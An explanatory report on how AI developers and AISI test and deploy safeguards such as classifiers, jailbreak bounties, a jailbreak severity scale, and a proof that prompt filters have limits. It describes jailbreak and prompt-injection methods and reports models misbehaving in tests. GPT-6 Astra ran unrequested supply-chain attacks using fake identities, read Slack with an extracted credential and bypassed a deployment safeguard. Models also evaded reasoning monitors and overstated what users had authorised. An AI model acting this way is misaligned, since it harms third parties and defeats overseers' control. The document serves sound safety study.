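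odds of being an attacker = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 3^8 ≈ 0.66

That is enough to justify a closer look but not a ban. If the attacker sends two requests from each of four accounts, the chance for any one account stays below one in 1,000.

This kind of review requires the company to keep past conversations, which is one reason Anthropic stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic says it won't use this data to train Claude, logs every time an employee reads it, and deletes almost all of it after 30 days. Deleting the data protects users' privacy but limits the review, because if an attacker spreads a project over several months, the stored records may never include all of it at once.

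Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. In 2025, it was running more powerful classifiers on past conversations to look for jailbreaks and paying outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them.

### Tests of Fable 5

Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had its safeguards against hacking tested on realistic tasks such as exploiting software flaws and creating ransomware. The company chose tasks that models about as capable as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if a model failed a task, the cause would probably be the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect.

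| Test | What the testers attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method to the launch version | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
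| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

The public bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan, had the most attempts but isn't the strongest evidence. Participants attacked a different model, and its activation probe was trained separately from Fable 5's. They had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic estimates that they spent about 1,000 hours in total, which means around 100 attempts an hour, so many attempts were probably small variations on one another. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

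The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, but 2,000 failed submissions can't rule out a small weakness. If each had an independent 0.15% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 2,000 failed. An attacker with the same chance per attempt would probably succeed within 1,000 tries.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The attacker could send the target model up to 400 messages and return to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. Anthropic considers the 5% unimportant because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

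The 5% presumably leaves out anything Opus 4.8 would do after a fallback, since the safeguards were blocking requests in this test. This omission matters because the same attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete more than half of the tasks.

One outside partner tried single harmful questions with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 answered none of them. Within a few hours, AISI's experts, who could develop new methods, got it to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably make it complete a long one. These results suggest that testers learn little about how a system will withstand a skilled attacker by trying a fixed list of known jailbreaks.

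AISI had not finished its work when Fable 5 launched. It warned that the time it had spent did not measure the safeguards' relative strength, because it had needed to adapt its methods to longer tasks. Still, partial success after a few days is uncomfortably close to the limit of what Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand.

Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. It found that the classifiers responded both to risky words and to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces appeared together. This fits with Trajectory Labs' later experience with Fable 5.1, where no single conversation contained enough of the pieces.

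### Tests of Fable 5.1

For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reran its automated attacker with an improved set of tasks and eight runs per model. The new model was about as resistant as Fable 5, even though Anthropic had reduced its false alarms. The classifiers got a perfect score on a separate set of harmful examples, which means this test can't measure how much room for improvement remains.

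Outside testers found few breaches. Besides Trajectory Labs' work, 10a Labs tried over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker also got no working exploits in 24 scenarios built around known flaws. It then sought useful information on 100 clearly harmful questions and 100 that could have had a legitimate purpose, and succeeded on none of the first group and two of the second. Two successes are too few to show that ambiguous requests are more likely to get through, but both jailbreaks in Fable 5's bug bounty also involved ambiguous tasks.

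The Fable 5.1 system card reports no safeguard tests by AISI. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, before its release. The Financial Times reported that the decision caused concern within the British government. The published evidence for Fable 5.1 therefore comes from Anthropic and testers it worked with, and includes no tests by the government experts who found the most worrying weakness in Fable 5.

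### How long universal jailbreaks take to find

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, by December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The time needed to find such jailbreaks increased sharply in some cases. AISI looked for a universal jailbreak for biological weapons requests in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the older system in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

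This comparison involves only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects, so it doesn't show that safeguards in general had become 40 times stronger. AISI found that some other recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks. AISI also measured whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers.

The number of expert hours also won't necessarily keep rising, since attackers can automate some of the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying this technique to Fable 5's safeguards. They got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

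Counts of universal jailbreaks also depend on the definition. AISI uses the term for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. Anthropic's launch announcement defines it as anything that lets a person use the model as if its safeguards weren't there, which is harder to achieve. The method AISI found within hours worked in more than one area of hacking, so it might count as universal under AISI's looser definition. Anthropic's statement that outside testers found no universal jailbreaks referred specifically to long, multi-step tasks.

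### How Anthropic grades a jailbreak

After the dispute over Amazon's bypass, Anthropic proposed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In its June announcement, Anthropic distinguishes three types:

- A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but reaches only requests in the safety margin or, sometimes, ambiguous ones.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do something specific that is clearly harmful, such as building one kind of exploit.
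- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

The type alone doesn't determine the danger. A narrow jailbreak that reveals a serious flaw in widely used software could matter more than a universal one for a weak model. Anthropic therefore proposed four criteria, two for what the attacker gains and two for how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
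|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak helps experts do more than existing tools allow |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

A later version of the framework from Anthropic, published after Fable 5's return in July, adds up the four scores to place each jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Reviewers can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for example when a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous in combination with another.

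Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high capability score. The same behaviour would score zero today, because every scanner already detects the flaw and an attacker would gain nothing from the model's finding it.

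Measuring severity against existing tools avoids panic over information anyone can get. But the score then depends on an accurate comparison with other models, and the developer may have an interest in making that comparison look favourable. On Anthropic's evidence, for instance, the Amazon bypass would score close to zero for capability gain. Adding up the scores can also understate the danger of a broad, powerful jailbreak known only to one skilled group. A secret technique scores low on discoverability, even though secrecy would help the group use it for longer. Reviewers can raise the severity level in such cases, but only if they know about the jailbreak.

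By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This finding does not rule out jailbreaks at lower levels, which can still do harm.

### A mathematical limit on filtering

Better classifiers can reduce the misses found in these tests, but there are theoretical limits to what any external filter can guarantee. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some language models can't be made safe by any filter that reads only the prompt and runs significantly faster than the model.

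The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but takes a known amount of time to solve. In the version they use, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. But n is the product of two large primes, and the puzzle's creator knows both, so they can use a shortcut to find the solution.

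Ball and colleagues imagine an attacker who encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. This is possible because a language model chooses its words partly with random numbers, and the encrypted material looks random enough to replace those numbers. The resulting prompt is statistically almost indistinguishable from an innocent one.

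Ball and colleagues construct their model so that it recovers the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and carries it out. If solving the puzzle takes a million steps, a model that can perform two million will decrypt the request, but a filter limited to 100,000 can't detect that the prompt contains one. If the filter blocks such prompts, it must also block a similar share of harmless ones.

The result rests on several assumptions:

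- Time-lock puzzles must really be as slow to solve as cryptographers believe.
- The filter must have much less computing time than the model and no access to the model's internal workings when it judges a prompt.
- There must be many possible innocent prompts, so that the hidden material has somewhere to go.

Ball and colleagues also prove that when a model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail if the filter can't break the encryption.

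Ball and colleagues' result for filters that read both the prompt and the answer is more surprising, because it also covers filters with more computing time than the model. But it requires harm that is hard to recognise, and they acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. In the proof, an answer is harmful because of a message locked inside it, which only an idealised judge of harm can read. Their more realistic example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

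The computing assumption fits many deployed systems, such as Anthropic's January 2026 design, in which the small Haiku 4.5 helped guard Sonnet 4.5, but the rest of the construction fits less well. Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behavior is contrived, and nobody has shown that Claude or ChatGPT decodes and obeys requests hidden like this. The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but it doesn't give a miss rate for the models people use.

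Some deployed safeguards also fall outside the theorem about prompts. An activation probe might detect the request once the model has decoded it, and an exchange classifier might catch the answer. If that answer is a plain recipe for a nerve agent, it doesn't matter how well the attacker disguised the question. Neither safeguard is certain to work.

Ball and colleagues argue that attackers can end up exploiting weaknesses that look contrived. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that people had considered theoretical until attackers used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, though one case isn't enough to estimate how likely a similar failure is here.

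The theorem is most relevant to a company that puts its own filter around a model it didn't train and has no reason to trust. The supplier, or someone who tampered with the training, could have built in a hidden way to pass it instructions, and testing the filter on ordinary attacks might never reveal this. OpenAI and Anthropic train both their models and their classifiers, so they have less reason to worry about a deliberately hidden channel. Their more immediate problem is the weaker, accidental version that AISI describes, in which the model can interpret input that its monitor can't.

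## What remains in the model when the safeguards around it are absent

A classifier protects only the access points where its developer runs it. Fable 5's classifiers stop most hacking requests in Anthropic's apps, but the ability to answer those requests is still in the weights, which Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. If someone reaches those weights without going through the classifiers, the only remaining safeguard is the restraint the model learned in training.

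### Where the classifiers don't run

| Where the model runs | Which safeguards apply |
|---|---|
| The developer's own apps | Classifiers, any router and the app's system prompt |
| The API | Usually the classifiers, but the outside company writes the system prompt |
| Trusted access | Some classifiers, with others relaxed for approved users |
| Safety evaluations | Often no classifiers, because testers want to measure what the model can do |
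| Use inside the company | Whatever the developer requires of its own staff |
| Stolen weights | None |
| Openly released weights | None, unless the person running the model adds some |

Trusted access depends on the security of everyone who has it. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes unauthorised users reaching a restricted Mythos model through a contractor. According to EM360Tech, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the report, which does not confirm the breach.

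In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) judges that a sophisticated, well-funded state could have "a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic had no indication that any state was making this a priority.

Anyone can download openly released weights, so there is no need to steal them. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. If the same gap held for GPT-6 Astra, a model with similar hacking skills would be free to download between January and April 2027. The gap may well be longer for an advance as large as Astra's.

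Safeguards inside the weights aren't permanent either once someone else has the weights. AISI tested open protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning. Retraining covers more access points than a classifier does, but a thief with enough skill and computing power may be able to undo it.

### How much ability the safeguards hold back

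AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, gives some idea of what an attacker could gain from a leading model's weights. It simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6.

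AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But the network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. No security team was watching it, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI's versions of the models also lacked the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public versions have. So the result is mainly a warning about stolen weights and other unguarded access, and is weak evidence about what an ordinary ChatGPT user could do.

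### Astra's unrequested attacks

In Zero Energy, AISI told the models to break in. The behaviour in an earlier AISI test was more worrying because nobody had asked for it. AISI published the results on 28 September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

AISI gave a pre-release version of Astra a security test inside a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. None of these targets was part of the test.

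| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.

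Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI considers this the test's main limitation, though it thinks Astra could attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. AISI also notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol, which is about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks if Sol ran the same number.

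Both results can be right, because OpenAI measured everyday programming, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure. AISI also counted completed attacks, so a less capable model may score well partly because it can't finish one. Astra could therefore behave better than Sol in most work and still do more damage on the rare occasions when it ignores its limits.

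### The missing safeguards in July 2026

Models under evaluation did reach real systems in the incidents that came to light in July 2026. Three organisations were running the tests, and each had different safeguards missing:

| Who ran the tests | What was off or missing | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, using tests built by a partner | The cyber safeguards that ship with its released models were off, and a misconfiguration left internet access open | Better-isolated test environments, more monitoring, new requirements for partners and new tests before release |
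| AISI | It had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access, with no monitoring built to watch the test live | Tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended |
| OpenAI | The isolation around an internal evaluation failed | Stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all tool use and alignment tests before wider internal use |

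OpenAI's new monitoring can page staff, who can stop the work. The company also paused any internal work with Astra-based models that didn't meet the new rules.

Anthropic later checked its public safeguards and found that Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. It found a fourth incident in August, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, but has studied that one less closely. Willison similarly found it entirely unsurprising that AISI's agents attacked real targets, because they had open internet access and no cyber classifiers.

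The missing safeguards explain how the attacks got out, but not why the models attempted them. AISI's *Incident Report* lists some possible reasons, including a very difficult task and instructions that sometimes made it look impossible to solve within its limits. But some agents went beyond those limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

Evaluators commonly switched off the classifiers, since a tester who leaves them on may learn very little about the model. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic states that external evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers on, although its incident assessment still allows partners that meet certain requirements to test pre-release models without the cyber safeguards.

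In one of the card's tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker hid malicious instructions in material that Fable 5.1 would read during programming tasks, and succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. But the hacking classifier had sent most of the requests to Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses. The attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

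This is useful to a customer, who gets the whole system, including the fallback, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 itself is immune to such attacks. Even with no successes in 369 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8%, and these were only the requests that the classifier had rated safe enough to let through. Someone who stole the weights would run Fable 5.1 on every request, including those the classifier would have sent to the fallback.

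### Harmful users and misbehaving models

Developers built the classifiers in these products mainly to stop a model from helping someone who wants to do harm. When someone does ask for such help, the dangerous content appears in the request, the answer or both. A model can also do something wrong on its own initiative while carrying out a harmless request, and then there may be no forbidden text to flag.

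Socket describes several examples from OpenAI's simulation of internal programming tasks. In one, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard on a live system. An employee with permission might reasonably type the same commands, so a classifier that looks for dangerous knowledge would be unlikely to flag them. It would need information about what the user had authorised to detect the fault.

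The two faults overlap when a misbehaving model starts hacking, because an exploit looks much the same whether or not a user asked for it. That is why Fable 5's classifiers would have caught incidents in which no user was trying to misuse the model. But approved security professionals use models with these classifiers relaxed, so their work relies more on the model itself staying within limits.

Anthropic tested how far instructions could restrain Opus 4.7 after an incident in which it attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. When researchers reran the model from points in the original record, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding proof that the company was real barely changed this rate. A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted reduced it to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit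 prohibition in the user's message reduced it to zero.

A clear instruction may thus prevent much misconduct, but only if somebody thinks to write it. Even with AISI's rewrite, Astra still attacked occasionally.

Developers have begun to add monitors for misconduct by models as well as misuse by users. OpenAI now runs one whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, but regards the model's own alignment as the "primary lever" and monitoring as an extra layer. A classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks dangerous actions and would have stopped two of the three main incidents.

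Some of these monitors read the model's written reasoning, which can mislead them. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic's new offline monitor was misled by this reasoning and would have missed the incident, although it caught the others. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to carry out sabotage. A classifier that looks only at the model's actions avoids this weakness, but it can't use reasoning that might reveal a plan before the model carries it out.

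The Fable 5.1 card also reports that the model worked around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

A small amount of unguarded use can matter as much as a large amount of guarded use:

harmful actions = tasks × rate of attempts × share not stopped

Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks. Customers give it a million tasks, and safeguards stop 99% of the attempts. Staff give it another 10,000 tasks with no safeguards. Each group suffers one harmful action on average, even though staff account for only about 1% of the tasks.

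If the developer makes the customers' safeguards ten times better, so that they stop 99.9% of attempts, the total falls from 2 to 1.1. Training that halves the model's rate of attempts lowers the total to 1, because the training works for both groups. With these invented numbers, safeguards that stopped 99% of the staff's attempts would lower the total almost as much, to 1.01, but a developer can't add safeguards to a stolen copy.

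### A self-harm fix that works in one product

External fixes can also leave a company's own products safer than those that other companies build with its models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier Claude models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai and was working on a training fix for future releases.

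Like a classifier or a router, a system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. It was a sensible first response because Anthropic could protect claude.ai users without waiting for another model. But a company might use the API to build a tutoring app for teenagers, and its system prompt may explain how to teach algebra without mentioning self-harm. If a student then mentions wanting to die, the app gets the model's original behaviour unless the company has written suitable instructions or added its own safeguard.

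A company that uses Claude through the API may not realise that it needs to add its own safeguards. If its staff try Claude on claude.ai and find the answers thoughtful, they may assume that the API will answer the same way. Training would change Claude's answers in both products, as OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 for distressed users did in ChatGPT and the API, although it wouldn't guarantee a good answer in either.

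### Do external safeguards make developers complacent?

A developer that can hide a fault behind a classifier, a router or a system prompt may feel less pressure to correct the model. The self-harm case fits this worry, because the fix on claude.ai let Anthropic postpone the training. OpenAI likewise kept GPT-4o available behind its distress router for months while it improved a different model.

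Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic release, lends the worry some further support. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and the claude.ai system prompt again improved the results. Anthropic may have tolerated a weaker model because the prompt compensated for it. It could also be that training is difficult and a change intended to help elsewhere made these answers worse.

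But there is also evidence that OpenAI still cares how the model itself behaves, even with classifiers around it. The company runs its main tests of harmful requests without the safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. Astra did about as well as Sol or better on all of OpenAI's safety evaluations. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better while adding more external protection.

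Anthropic says that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail", and it has made some progress toward that aim. In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built, which could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training caused the improvement, though it never found a single root cause of the original problem.

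Mythos 5.1 improved on an unusually bad result, but it still took severely harmful actions more often than the older models Opus 4.6 (21% of runs) and Opus 4.7 (22%). These rates come from a test in which another AI model tried to provoke misbehaviour, and the models that misbehaved had correctly concluded that the situation was fake.

These results make it hard to argue that external safeguards have stopped developers from improving their models. The safeguards may still have delayed particular repairs, plausibly including the self-harm fix. Measuring that delay would require knowing what Anthropic would have done without a system prompt to change.

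Confidence in training can also make people complacent. AISI hadn't specifically told its agents not to deceive people or misuse their internet access, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It was also slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still acceptable as the models improved.

Tests without safeguards help keep pressure on developers because they reveal faults that safeguards hide in the finished product. Anthropic's new rule for external evaluations makes testing safer, but outsiders could find fewer of the model's own faults as a result. AISI found Astra's unrequested attacks only because OpenAI let it test the model with the classifiers off.
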